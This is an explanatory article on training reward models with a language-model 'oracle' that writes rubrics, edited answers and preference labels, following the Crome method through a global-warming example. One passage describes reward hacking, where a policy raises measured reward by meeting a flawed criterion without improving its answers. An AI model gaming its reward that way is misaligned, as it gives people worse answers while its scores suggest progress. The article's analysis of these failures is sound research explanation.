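# Using a language model to write the criteria, edits and labels that train reward models

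## What is a reward model, and why ask another language model what makes an answer good?

A reward model takes a question and an answer and outputs one number, which is higher for a better answer. Developers use that number to train a second language model, called the policy. The policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers can also leave the policy unchanged, sample several answers to the same question and keep the one with the highest score. The reward model replaces a formula that nobody knows how to write. There is no equation for a good explanation of a rental contract, for example, but most people can compare two explanations and pick one.

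For years, paid annotators picked the better answer. Now another language model increasingly does this. It may also list what a good answer should contain and write altered copies of answers that do better or worse on one item of the list. A strong language model used this way is called an oracle.

### From preference pairs to a score

The standard training data for a reward model is a set of preference pairs, each made up of a question, two answers and a label for the better answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected such pairs for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors did the ranking, with four to nine answers per question. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, and the reward-model data covered some 33,000 questions. To make the reward model, OpenAI took a language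 model with 6 billion parameters, removed its last layer, which predicts the next word, and trained it to output a single score instead.

Training needs a rule that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $r(x, A)$ for the score of answer $A$ to question $x$. The probability that $A$ beats $B$ is then

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

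where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If $A$ scores 2 and $B$ scores 1, the difference is 1 and the probability is about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95.

The loss for one pair is $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability the reward model gives to the annotator's choice. Suppose $A$ scores 2 and $B$ scores 1. If the annotator chose $A$, the loss is 0.31, and the update widens the gap between the scores a little. If the annotator chose $B$, the loss is 1.31, and the update narrows the gap, with a gradient almost three times as large. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

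The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same 0.73, and a score of 2 means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that answers written by the contractors averaged zero. The labels are relative too. Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), points out that the chosen answer need only be better than the rejected one, and both can be wrong.

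People also disagree about which answer is better. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. When OpenAI trained reward models on the choices of four groups of contractors and tested them on a fifth, the models predicted the new group's choices 69.6% of the time, nearly as often as the contractors agreed with one another.

### The label carries no reasons

Suppose answer $A$ gives the right date and answer $B$ doesn't. $A$ is also twice as long, uses bullet points and opens with "Sure!". The annotator picked $A$ because of the date, but the dataset records only that $A$ won, so any of the four differences could equally explain the choice. Over thousands of pairs, the reward model learns to give weight to whatever separates winners from losers, and length is much easier to detect than a correct date. A spurious feature is a property that is associated with preferred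 answers in the data but doesn't make them better.

The problem is clearest in mathematics. To learn to reward correct final answers, a reward model would have to solve the problems. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a Bradley-Terry model struggles to do this and relies on how detailed the solution looks. The preference data encourages such shortcuts. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work showing that longer answers are over-represented among the chosen ones. Some shortcuts rely on very simple features, several of which *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures by counting characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that produce bold text.

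Sometimes the label itself is wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that an annotator may reward a wrong answer for its confident tone. A reward model that learns perfectly from such labels will reproduce the annotator's mistake.

Length still distorts reward models' scores, although developers have known about the problem for years. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader of a standard ranking. For each grade-school maths problem, they prepared a correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). A sound reward model should rank the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often with or without the padding, but none of the five did. The oldest design did no better than chance on answers of ordinary length but favoured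 correct answers once they were padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data against length bias, instead tended to mark long answers down, sometimes below short wrong ones. Accuracy also fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty.

Correcting for spurious features one at a time looks unpromising. Someone has to think of each feature in advance, and the correction can overshoot. It can also remove a useful signal, because a longer answer is sometimes better. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that two ways of removing length bias lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on questions where annotators had favoured the longer answer.

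The alternative is to make a list of what does matter, which should be much shorter, and build training examples around it. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents Crome, a method based on this idea that was developed at Google DeepMind and partner universities. This approach requires someone to supply both the list and the examples.

### Three jobs for an oracle

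One of the oracle's jobs is to write criteria. Given a question, it lists what a good answer needs. For a question about a medicine, the list might include "states the maximum daily dose" and "warns about alcohol". Each item is a criterion, and the list, often with weights, is a rubric. A human expert does the same job when drawing up a marking scheme.

The oracle also rewrites existing answers to be better or worse on one criterion, for instance by changing the dose to a wrong one and leaving the rest alone. A human editor could do this, but the work is fussy and requires knowledge of the subject. The InstructGPT contractors instead wrote answers from scratch and ranked the model's.

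The remaining job is labeling, in which the oracle sees two answers and picks the better one, a choice an annotator would otherwise make.

A project can use a language model for only one of these jobs, and each job can go wrong in a different way. If a criterion doesn't belong on the list, every edit based on it is misdirected. A clumsy edit changes more than intended. A wrong label trains the reward model on the opposite of the truth, even when the criterion and the edit are sound.

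The obvious reason to use a language model instead of people to label answers is that it costs less. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated the cost of a label at $0.06 from a language model and $0.67 from a person. The gap has widened a great deal since then. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (updated in 2026) gives $1 to more than $10 for a human label and less than one cent for an AI label.

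The best figures on writing criteria come from medicine. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) had 20 clinicians write rubrics for judging AI-written patient notes. Each accepted rubric took 17.7 minutes on average and cost about $29.50. OpenAI's o3 wrote one for each of the 823 cases for about $14 in total, or roughly $0.02 apiece. A clinician's rubric was accepted only if the note the clinician liked best outscored the one they liked least in all three scoring runs, and only about half passed. The comparison somewhat favors o3, because its rubrics were not put through that test. Checking them would add to their cost, but not plausibly enough to close a gap of more than a thousand to one.

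Shah and colleagues wanted rubrics for evaluation, where a few hundred cases can be enough, but training needs far more. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated a separate rubric for each of about 20,000 medical questions and about as many science questions. At the clinicians' pace and price, 20,000 rubrics would take 5,900 hours and cost $590,000, compared with $400 at o3's price. Using a model therefore improves coverage, because with human authors most training questions would never get their own rubric.

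Speed also matters, perhaps more than price for a well-funded laboratory. Lambert describes a typical contract for human preference data as running for six weeks, with popular subjects such as mathematics and coding booked weeks ahead. If developers change their minds about what they want, they need new labels, which they can get from an oracle by changing its instructions and running it again.

### What the word "oracle" assumes

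In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that returns the right answer by definition. Calling a language model an oracle is therefore an assumption, because the method treats the model's criteria, edits and labels as correct though they may be wrong. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge this in their abstract, which describes the rubrics as those that are "(or the oracle deems to be)" causally relevant.

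A statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), explains that using AI labels replaces the probability that a person prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ with the probability that an AI does. If the AI's probabilities are biased or overconfident, they can distort what the policy learns to aim for.

Human labels are also imperfect, as the 72.6% agreement shows, so the fair comparison is between two imperfect measures of quality. Their errors probably differ. Forty contractors have different quirks, some of which cancel out. One model consulted 20,000 times is likely to show the same bias each time, and a reward model can learn a consistent bias as easily as it learns a real quality.

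The assumption has some support. The same review cites results in which AI labels matched human ones for training on summarisation and dialogue. But picking the better of two finished answers is a narrower task than saying, before seeing any answer, what a good one must contain, so success at labelling is weak evidence that a model can write good criteria.

### How criteria became training material

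Language models began writing edits and labels before they began writing criteria. In InstructGPT, people supplied both the instructions and the judgments. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022) reported an experiment at Anthropic in which people wrote only a short list of roughly ten principles. A model criticised and rewrote its own answers using a principle drawn at random, and later chose between pairs of answers by the same principles. Those choices served as the labels for harmlessness, while the labels for helpfulness still came from people. Besides reducing cost, the method was meant to make the training objectives easier to understand. Bai and colleagues argued that tens of thousands of human labels "do not shed much light on AI training objectives" because nobody can summarise them, whereas anyone can read ten principles.

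The same principles applied to every question, which limited how specific they could be. "Be harmless", for example, does not specify what an answer about drug doses should include. Work in 2025 and 2026 therefore moved to criteria written for each question, which expert-written tests such as HealthBench had already used for evaluation. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes a constitution as a prior distribution over criteria, fixed before any question arrives, and a rubric as what that distribution becomes once the question is known. According to another survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), explicit criteria served mainly to evaluate finished models until 2023 and became a training signal only later.

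### Two uses for a list of criteria

Developers can use criteria to build training data for a reward model. In Crome, the oracle's criteria guide the edits, the edits become preference pairs, and the reward model trains on the pairs. The finished model scores a new answer without a list of criteria. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also uses criteria after training. It starts from labelled pairs, has a language model work out criteria by contrasting the preferred answer with the rejected one, and uses the results to train both a model that writes rubrics and a reward model that judges with them.

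Or developers can skip the trained reward model and check the criteria directly. In *Rubrics as Rewards* a language model writes 7 to 20 criteria for each question with a reference answer in view. During training a second language model, the verifier, decides whether each new answer from the policy meets each criterion. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j} w_j}$$

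Here $c_j$ is 1 if answer $y$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 if not, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights by category: 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. If a rubric has one criterion of each kind, an answer that misses only the optional one earns 2.6/2.9, or about 0.90, and an answer that misses only the essential one earns 1.9/2.9, or about 0.66. The second score seems generous. They also tried giving the verifier the whole list and asking for a single rating, which did better overall.

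It is easy to switch between the two uses because, as Shan and Shao note, scores on individual criteria can yield a reward or a preference label. But the uses differ in how much computation they need. A trained reward model scores an answer in one pass. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question, so a verifier that applies 7 to 20 criteria one at a time must run 112 to 320 checks before the policy can learn from that question.

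Mistakes also show up in different places. When the rubric is the reward, anyone can see a bad criterion by reading the rubric, but the policy is rewarded for meeting it every time the question comes up. This can lead directly to reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises but the answers don't improve. When the criteria only shaped the training data, the same mistake is absorbed into the reward model's parameters, along with the effects of thousands of other pairs. It may do less damage there, but it is much harder to find.

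## How does an oracle list criteria and edit answers along them?

Crome starts with about 60,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and adds edited copies of the answers. Srivastava and colleagues call the pairs human preference data, although GPT-4 produced UltraFeedback's ratings. The oracle is Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and inexpensive Google model. For each pair, the oracle names five traits that matter for the question, lists five things that raise or lower each trait, rewrites both answers one trait at a time, and marks each rewrite as a pass or a fail.

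Srivastava and colleagues print the prompts for these steps and follow one pair through all of them. In that pair, the user asks for a table showing two potential causes of global warming.

### Why change one trait at a time?

In the earlier example, the winning answer had the right date and bullet points, and the losing answer had neither. If we write +1 for a feature an answer has and −1 for one it lacks, the winner is (+1, +1) and the loser is (−1, −1). Their difference is (2, 2), so either feature could account for the label.

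If we change only the winner's date, to a wrong one, the edited copy is (−1, +1), and subtracting it from the original gives (2, 0). The bullet points cancel, which leaves only the date to explain why the original is better. The method's main attraction is that everything else the edit left alone cancels too, including features nobody has noticed.

Behind this is a causal model, a statement of which things determine which. Write $Q$ for the question, $A$ for the answer and $C(A)$ for the answer's causal traits, such as accuracy. Srivastava and colleagues assume that true quality $R^*$ depends on nothing else:

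$$R^*(Q, A) = f^*(Q, C(A))$$

The remaining features, $SP(A)$, are spurious, meaning they add no information about quality once the question and the causal traits are known. Two answers that are equally accurate, complete and clear are equally good, even if one is twice as long. Srivastava and colleagues also assume that there are few causal traits and many spurious features, most of them unknown.

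They also assume that the link from question and traits to quality would stay the same if different people labelled the answers or a different model wrote them, while the link between quality and bullet points might disappear. For example, one group of annotators may like bullet points and another may not, but both want the date to be right.

That is plausible for a date, but less plausible for how to balance traits. If one reader wants a short answer and another wants a thorough one, the function $f^*$ itself differs between them. Some disagreements among the InstructGPT contractors were presumably about such trade-offs.

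In Crome's causal model, the ideal edit is the counterfactual answer the same writer would have produced if one trait had been different and everything else that shaped the text, including the writer's habits of style, had stayed the same. Nobody can observe that answer, so Crome approximates it with the oracle's rewrite. Srivastava and colleagues describe the causal model as conceptual and the oracle's traits as proxies for the real ones.

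In the June 2025 version of the paper, Srivastava and colleagues turned the cancelling argument into a theorem. They treated every trait and every spurious feature as either present or absent, let quality depend on the traits singly and in pairs, and asked how well a regression on edited pairs recovers those effects. With $k$ traits, $\ell$ spurious features and $m$ edited pairs, the error is at most a constant times

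$$\lVert \theta_{\text{rest}} \rVert_1 \left( \frac{4}{k} + \sqrt{\frac{8 \log (k+\ell)}{m}} \right)$$

where $\lVert \theta_{\text{rest}} \rVert_1$ is the combined size of all the true effects except the few largest. The number of spurious features matters only through its logarithm. With five traits, going from 100 spurious features to 10,000 raises the second term by only about 41%.

For five traits, however, the bound guarantees nothing. Under the proof's conditions, the regression can set aside fewer than $k/80$ of the largest effects, which here means none, and the bound's constant is about 5.7. The bound is then more than four times the combined size of all the effects, so a model that estimated every effect as zero would satisfy it. The theorem supports the general idea of editing one trait at a time, but not the version with five traits per question.

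The theorem also requires edits that never change a spurious feature. A diagram in the June version shows some of these features changing with the trait, as length does with clarity, and Crome adds tie pairs partly to deal with them. The ICLR version omits the theorem and describes Crome as "inspired by" a causal model, where the June version used "grounded in".

### Five traits and their weights

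In the first prompt, the oracle plays the part of a reward model. It receives the question and two answers, with no sign of which one won, and has to name five "mutually exclusive" traits for rating an answer. It also gives each trait an importance score, and the five scores must add up to 1. For the global-warming question it returned:

| Trait | Importance |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.30 |
| Completeness | 0.25 |
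| Clarity | 0.20 |
| Format | 0.15 |
| Conciseness | 0.10 |

Crome doesn't use the scores in any later prompt or in the training loss. Unlike *Rubrics as Rewards*, it treats all the traits alike, so the oracle writes as many edits for Conciseness, scored 0.1, as for Accuracy, scored 0.3. A doubtful trait at the bottom of the list can therefore do as much harm as one at the top.

Srivastava and colleagues mention a review of each list for coherence and consistency. The checking prompts they print, however, apply only to the edits.

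Under the instructions, traits should depend largely on the question, but these five would suit almost any request for information. Only format has an obvious link to this request. To test how much the list depends on the oracle, Srivastava and colleagues compared Gemini 2.0 Flash's traits with those from Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, on 50 random questions from UltraFeedback. GPT-5.1 counted an average of 3.72 shared traits out of five, and Gemini 3 Pro counted 3.52.

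The overlap is encouraging, but part of it comes from generic criteria that suit almost any question. Srivastava and colleagues print the lists for ten of the questions, and clarity appears on at least one list for seven of them. For a question about which layer of a standard networking model the protocol TCP runs at, both oracles listed correctness (or accuracy), conciseness, completeness, clarity and context. They gave more specific criteria for narrower tasks, such as spelling for a sentence to be corrected and efficiency for a piece of code. Both oracles also come from Google, so they may share tendencies that a model from another company would not have.

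### Twenty-five elements

A word like "Accuracy" is too vague to guide an edit, so in the second step the oracle takes one trait at a time and lists exactly five elements that affect it, noting whether each raises or lowers it. The list must exclude "non-causal heuristics", in the prompt's words.

The elements are much more specific than the traits. For Accuracy, the oracle listed a correct explanation of how greenhouse gases trap heat and another of how changes in land use alter albedo, the share of sunlight a surface reflects. Both raise the trait. The elements that lower it are wrong or irrelevant details, missing causal links, and any suggestion that global warming has a single cause.

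Five traits with five elements each make 25 elements, and side by side they no longer look mutually exclusive. Fourteen of the 25 come down to five ideas, each of which turns up under more than one trait:

| What the answer does | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity | Format | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how each cause leads to warming | raises | raises | raises | | |
| Leaves out important details | lowers | lowers | lowers | | raises |
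| Gives specific examples | | raises | raises | | |
| Refers to a source the reader can't see | | | lowers | lowers | |
| Opens with an introductory sentence | | | | raises | lowers, if unnecessary |

By the oracle's account, explaining the mechanism makes the answer clearer, more accurate and more complete. The edits also show this overlap, since the upgrades for Accuracy, Completeness and Clarity all add nearly the same sentence, saying that these gases trap heat in the atmosphere.

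The label on the pair is still right despite this overlap, because an answer that explains the mechanism is better whether the trait is called clarity, accuracy or completeness. But the overlap weakens the claim to isolate traits. The causal model requires changing clarity while holding accuracy and completeness fixed, and with these definitions the most natural way to improve clarity also changes the other two.

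### Ten edits per pair

In the third step, the oracle rewrites an answer. It receives the question, the answer, the name of a trait and the trait's five elements. It identifies which elements are present, changes them so that the trait improves or worsens significantly, and tries to leave everything else alone. It then checks its work and returns the new answer with its reasoning.

The oracle upgrades only the rejected answer and degrades only the chosen one. With five traits, each pair yields five upgrades and five degradations, or about 600,000 edits for the whole dataset. Srivastava and colleagues estimate that generating them costs roughly $120, or a fiftieth of a cent per edit. The printed prompts imply 26 oracle calls per pair: one for the traits, five for the elements, ten for the edits and ten for the checks. The $120 estimate seems to cover only the edits.

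The rejected answer on global warming was a bare table. Its first row listed carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide, along with the activities that release them, but didn't explain why these gases warm the planet. Its second row covered land use in almost as little detail. A line below the table referred the reader to "Table 1", which didn't exist.

For the Accuracy upgrade, the oracle kept the table and added scientific explanations. In the first row, it explained that the gases trap heat. In the second, it added that darker surfaces absorb more sunlight than lighter ones, and that changes in land use can reduce evaporation and so add to the warming. It also removed the reference to Table 1, as it did in all five upgrades, although it had listed such references only under Clarity and Format.

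The chosen answer had the same table with fuller descriptions, an opening sentence and a closing note that global warming has many causes. The Accuracy degradation keeps this structure and a similar length but makes the explanations wrong. Greenhouse gases now "make the sky brighter", cleared land warms because it "becomes smoother", and the closing note claims that there is one major cause. Because the two answers look alike, a reward model has to tell them apart by the accuracy of their content.

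The oracle used the chosen answer as its standard of accuracy, but that answer wrongly says that cleared land reflects less sunlight than forest. Clearing a forest usually makes the land reflect more, because forests are darker than most of what replaces them. The degraded copy is still worse and the pair is useful, but neither the annotation nor the oracle's list, which has Accuracy at the top, identified the error.

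The oracle degraded Completeness by emptying the description column, Format by turning the table into ordinary text with almost the same wording, and Conciseness by padding the answer with repetition and chatter.

Each edited answer then forms a preference pair with its original. An upgraded answer ranks above the rejected answer it came from, and a chosen answer ranks above its degraded copy. The direction of the edit supplies the label, which saves a lot of judging because nobody has to decide which version is better overall. But the label is reliable only to the extent that the edited trait makes an answer better.

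The heading of the degradation prompt restricts it to "Non-Safety" cases, and Srivastava and colleagues do not publish an equivalent for safety questions. It is therefore unclear, for example, how the oracle makes a refusal worse.

### Pass or fail

In the last step, a language model compares each edit with its original. The edit passes only if the named trait changed noticeably in the right direction and everything else stayed the same. Srivastava and colleagues don't name a separate model for this check, so the oracle presumably checks its own edits.

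All five degradations of the global-warming answer passed, and so did every upgrade except one of the five, Conciseness. For that upgrade, the oracle deleted the column headings and the reference to Table 1 but kept the descriptions word for word, which left the answer slightly shorter and without a proper table. The verifier doesn't give reasons for its verdicts, but the edit may have failed because it damaged the table or because it cut too little, and either would justify a fail.

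The edit had little chance of success anyway, because the rejected answer was already the shorter of the two, with no greeting or closing note. When Srivastava and colleagues describe the causal model, they upgrade an answer on a trait where it is weak. In practice, the oracle upgrades every rejected answer on all five traits, assuming it has room to improve on each. But rejected answers often have some strengths, such as brevity in this case.

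The check looks too lenient in some cases. The padded Conciseness degradation repeats that cleared land reflects less sunlight, then implies in the next sentence that it reflects more. The edit passed even though it introduced this contradiction, which is a change in accuracy or clarity. Srivastava and colleagues give no overall pass rate, and one worked example is weak evidence of how strict the check is. The main text illustrates the training data with a paraphrased Conciseness upgrade of this same answer, which may be the appendix edit that failed the check.

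### Can an answer become more concise by leaving out essentials?

The oracle counts omitting "essential details or context" as an increase in conciseness. Omitting them does shorten the answer, but most people use "concise" to mean making the same points in fewer words.

The difference matters because the elements go straight into the prompt for the upgrade. An oracle that followed its own list could delete the explanation of the greenhouse effect, call the result more concise, and produce a pair in which the less complete answer is labeled as better. The reward model would then learn to prefer incomplete answers.

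Only the verifier prevents this. It should fail such an edit, because the deletion also lowers Completeness. In the worked example, the oracle left the descriptions alone. But with 60,000 questions, many lists will contain a similar element, and the safeguard is another judgement by a language model. Writing a better definition in the second step would be easier than catching the resulting edits in the fourth.

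Conciseness is also an awkward trait because it is partly about length, which Srivastava and colleagues give as a standard example of a spurious feature. Rewarding Conciseness is compatible with treating length as spurious if the trait means avoiding repetition and irrelevant material, but not if it means a low word count. The oracle's list contains elements of both meanings.

### Is format a cause of quality?

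The oracle gave Format a weight of 0.15, but Srivastava and colleagues give formatting and length as examples of spurious features. These can both be right, because in the causal model quality depends on the question as well as on the answer's traits. Format matters when a user asks for a table and gets a paragraph. Someone who asks for the fastest way to become an electrician has expressed no wish about layout, so a reward model that scores answers higher for headings and lists there is rewarding a spurious feature.

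Srivastava and colleagues illustrate the bias with several examples, including the electrician question. Annotators chose a short answer about apprenticeships and the licensing exam over a long, heavily structured one that suggested a degree in electrical engineering. Another example is less convincing. A user asks for a plumbing plan described "in natural language", and the rejected answer is a list of fixtures. The list format, which the paper calls spurious, was part of what was wrong with that answer, because the user had asked for prose.

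Other features can also be causal for one question and spurious for another. For a control experiment, Srivastava and colleagues chose emoji, length, formatting, fluency and active or passive voice as a fixed set of spurious features. But fluency matters in a translation, and both oracles listed it as a criterion when the question was how to translate an Italian sentence into Polish. This is a good argument for having an oracle write a new list for each question, and against using any fixed list, including one of features to ignore.

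Even for one question, a trait can be partly causal and partly spurious. The user wanted a table, so clear columns with headings matter. But the oracle's elements for Format also include a short introductory sentence acknowledging the question, which the user did not request. In the Format upgrade, the oracle added such a sentence and removed the reference to Table 1. The edit passed, so the pair trains the reward model to score an answer higher when it opens this way. Elsewhere in the paper, Srivastava and colleagues warn that reward models may learn to favour polite openings such as "Sure, I can help you with that."

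### The oracle knows which answer won

The introductory sentence probably came from the chosen answer, which opened with "Sure, here is a table". The oracle gets two unlabelled answers when it names the traits, but when it names the elements, the same answers appear under the headings "Accepted Answer" and "Rejected Answer". The prompt includes an instruction to use them only as illustrations, but the oracle still has the labels before it starts to explain what makes an answer good.

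The elements in the example follow the chosen answer closely. Under Completeness, the oracle listed the mechanism behind each cause, an example of the effects of land use, and an acknowledgement that there are other causes. The chosen answer had all three, while the rejected answer barely touched on the mechanism and lacked the other two. Under Clarity and Format, the oracle warned against references to outside material, such as "See Table 1", which is a flaw in the rejected answer. The Completeness upgrade ends with a close paraphrase of the chosen answer's closing note.

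The label helps the oracle because it carries information about what annotators value. An oracle that ignored it might list traits on which the two answers don't differ. *OpenRubrics* contrasts preferred and rejected answers for this reason. In the global-warming pair, most of the borrowed elements are sensible, since an explanation of the mechanism improves the table.

The oracle may justify a label regardless of why the annotator chose it. Suppose an annotator preferred an answer for its friendly opening. An oracle that knows which answer won can classify the opening as a causal trait, such as good format, and build edits around it. That one biased choice then produces up to ten new pairs, some of which repeat the kind of bias Crome is meant to remove from the training data.

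The size of the effect would be easy to measure by running the second prompt with the labels hidden, or with "Accepted" and "Rejected" swapped, and counting how many elements change. If the oracle still listed the explanation of the mechanism but no longer listed the introductory sentence, the explanation would seem to be a real cause of quality, and the introductory sentence would seem to have been listed only because of the label. Srivastava and colleagues report no such test.

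## How does a reward model learn from the edited answers?

Crome trains a reward model on the original pairs, the edited pairs, and tie pairs, which consist of two different answers that should get the same score. Srivastava and colleagues found that training without the tie pairs works fairly well, but Crome includes them because the edited pairs have a milder form of the problem they were meant to solve.

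### Edits drag other features along

Subtracting an edited answer from its original cancels only the features that the edit didn't change. Making an answer clearer usually takes more words, so an edit meant to produce a difference of (2, 0) in clarity and length produces (2, 2) instead. Length then explains the label as well as clarity does.

In the global-warming example, the better answer is clearly longer in five of the nine pairs that passed the check, because the upgrades for Accuracy, Completeness and Clarity add explanations and the degradations for Completeness and Clarity remove them. Only the Conciseness degradation produces a pair in which the better answer is clearly shorter, so a reward model that always preferred the longer answer would do well on this set.

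Srivastava and colleagues divide spurious features into those that stay the same during an edit and those that change with the trait being edited, and they consider the second group very hard to separate from the trait. Giving the language model a stricter prompt for writing the edits wouldn't help much, because it can't add an explanation without adding words.

More data of the same kind wouldn't help either. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified class of models and finds two ways for a spurious feature to gain weight. The feature can predict the preferred answer directly, or it can vary together with a real quality that does, as length does in the edited pairs. Both depend on how the pairs are distributed, not on how many there are.

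### Two answers to the wrong question

Crome makes a tie pair by taking two answers to one question and attaching both to an unrelated question. In the published example, both answers discuss the themes of *The Chances*, an English Renaissance comedy. The new question is how RS232 and RS485, two standards for serial communication, differ from a programmer's point of view. Neither answer helps the programmer, so Crome can correctly label the pair a tie without anyone judging the answers.

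The second answer about the play ends with a summary sentence. If the reward model has learned to score such sentences highly, it will score that answer higher even under the question about serial ports, and training on the tie will push the two scores together. The developer doesn't need to know about this bias or list spurious features, because no difference between the two answers, even one nobody has thought of, should count under the new question.

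Crome places pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labels them as ties. It takes these answers from both the original pairs and the edited ones. Two original answers differ in whatever ways chosen and rejected answers differ in the dataset. An answer and its edited copy differ in one trait and in anything else the edit changed, such as length. None of these differences makes either answer better for an unrelated question, so the tie applies to the other changes as well as the trait.

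The idea comes from *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), an earlier Google DeepMind method that builds all its extra data by shuffling answers between questions. For each original pair, RRM can add eight pairs in which an on-topic answer is preferred to an off-topic one, and six ties between off-topic answers. Crome keeps the ties but uses the oracle's edits in place of the other eight pairs. When the question is about serial ports, any answer about them is easy to rank above an essay on a comedy, so such a pair teaches a reward model about relevance but very little about accuracy.

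Some answers, however, suit almost any question. "I can't help with that" is useless to the programmer but may be the best reply to a request for help with a crime. If shuffling pairs a refusal with an essay under such a request, the tie label is wrong. RRM's other pairs can have a worse error, with a harmful on-topic answer labelled as better than a refusal.

This might explain why RRM did worse on safety questions when Lu, Yang and colleagues re-ran it on 70,000 pairs in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026). Accuracy on those questions fell from 83.2% to 68.9% for a small model and from 89.7% to 81.0% for a larger one, though average accuracy did not fall. It can't be the whole explanation, because safety accuracy rose in Liu and colleagues' own test.

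### Tie pairs that keep their question

Srivastava and colleagues also tried two kinds of tie pair in which both answers stay with their own question.

The simpler kind of tied pair consists of an answer and a paraphrase of it. The tie label is wrong if the paraphrase accidentally changes the content. The stylistic changes a language model makes when paraphrasing are also unlike the differences between the answers a reward model scores in real use.

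The other kind starts with a preference pair. A language model compares the two answers trait by trait, with instructions to consider "what is said, not how it's said", and then rewrites the worse answer to match the content of the better one while keeping its own style. In the global-warming pair, the bare table would gain the explanations and the note about other causes. The two answers should then differ only in style, which the tie label trains the reward model to ignore.

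Srivastava and colleagues give two reasons why this falls short. First, the content never matches exactly, and adding content also changes some spurious features, so the model can't learn from the pair to ignore those features. Second, the method depends on the oracle's list of traits. That list included an introductory sentence as part of good format, so the rewrite might copy the better answer's introduction, and the model would no longer learn from the pair to ignore it.

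A bad rewrite does more harm here than a badly chosen unrelated question usually does. If the rewritten answer is still worse, training on the tie label teaches the reward model to ignore a real difference in quality, which undoes some of what it learned from the edits.

### The combined loss

Crome trains on both kinds of pair at once. Write $\Delta_{wl}$ for the winner's score minus the loser's in a preference pair, and $\Delta_{12}$ for the difference between the two scores in a tie pair. The loss is

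$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\text{preference pairs}} \big(-\log \sigma(\Delta_{wl})\big) \; + \; \lambda \sum_{\text{tie pairs}} \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta_{12}) + \log \sigma(-\Delta_{12})\big]\right)$$

The first sum is the Bradley-Terry loss over original and edited pairs. The second is the tie term, weighted by $\lambda$, which is 1 in the experiments. Srivastava and colleagues print a minus sign before $\lambda$ in both the June 2025 and ICLR versions, but that would push tied answers apart. The form above uses the plus sign that their stated aim requires.

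The tie term is the average of the losses for the two possible labels, as if one annotator had picked the first answer and another had picked the second. If the scores are equal, the model gives each answer a probability of 0.5, and the term is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. If the scores differ by 2, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, the two losses are 0.127 and 2.127, and their average is 1.127. The term can't go below 0.693, so training can reduce it only by bringing the scores together.

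The slope of the tie term is $\tfrac{1}{2}\tanh(\Delta_{12}/2)$. It is 0 when the scores are equal, 0.38 when they differ by 2, and never more than 0.5. A tie pair that the model already scores equally therefore has no effect on training, and a pair with a huge gap has only slightly more effect than one with a moderate gap. Lu and colleagues, who regard ties as undefined in the standard Bradley-Terry setup, penalised the square of the score difference instead. The slope of that penalty keeps growing with the gap, so a few extreme pairs, including any with wrong labels, can have a large influence.

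Srivastava and colleagues train two types of reward model. One gives each answer a score, as in the formula. The other, which they use for most of their main results, takes both answers together as input and outputs the probability that the first is better. For a tie pair, the target probability is 0.5.

### Which pairs survive the filter?

Most of the generated pairs are not used to train the final model. Srivastava and colleagues first train a baseline reward model on the original data alone. For each new pair, they compare the baseline's predicted probability that the first answer wins with the target, which is 1 if the first answer should win, 0 if the second should, and 0.5 for a tie. They keep the pair only if the two numbers differ by more than 0.2. RRM uses essentially the same rule.

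Take the degraded answer with the empty description column. If the baseline already gives the original a 0.95 chance of winning, it is off by only 0.05, and the filter drops the pair. The degraded answer that says greenhouse gases brighten the sky is harder to spot. If the baseline gives the original a 0.6 chance there, it is off by 0.4, and the pair stays. (Both probabilities are invented for illustration.)

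Srivastava and colleagues describe the pairs that the filter keeps as ones on which the baseline is uncertain or incorrect. In a tie pair, both answers are useless, so the baseline should be uncertain. The filter therefore keeps a tie pair only if the baseline clearly prefers one answer, with a probability below 0.3 or above 0.7, which corresponds to a score difference of more than about 0.85.

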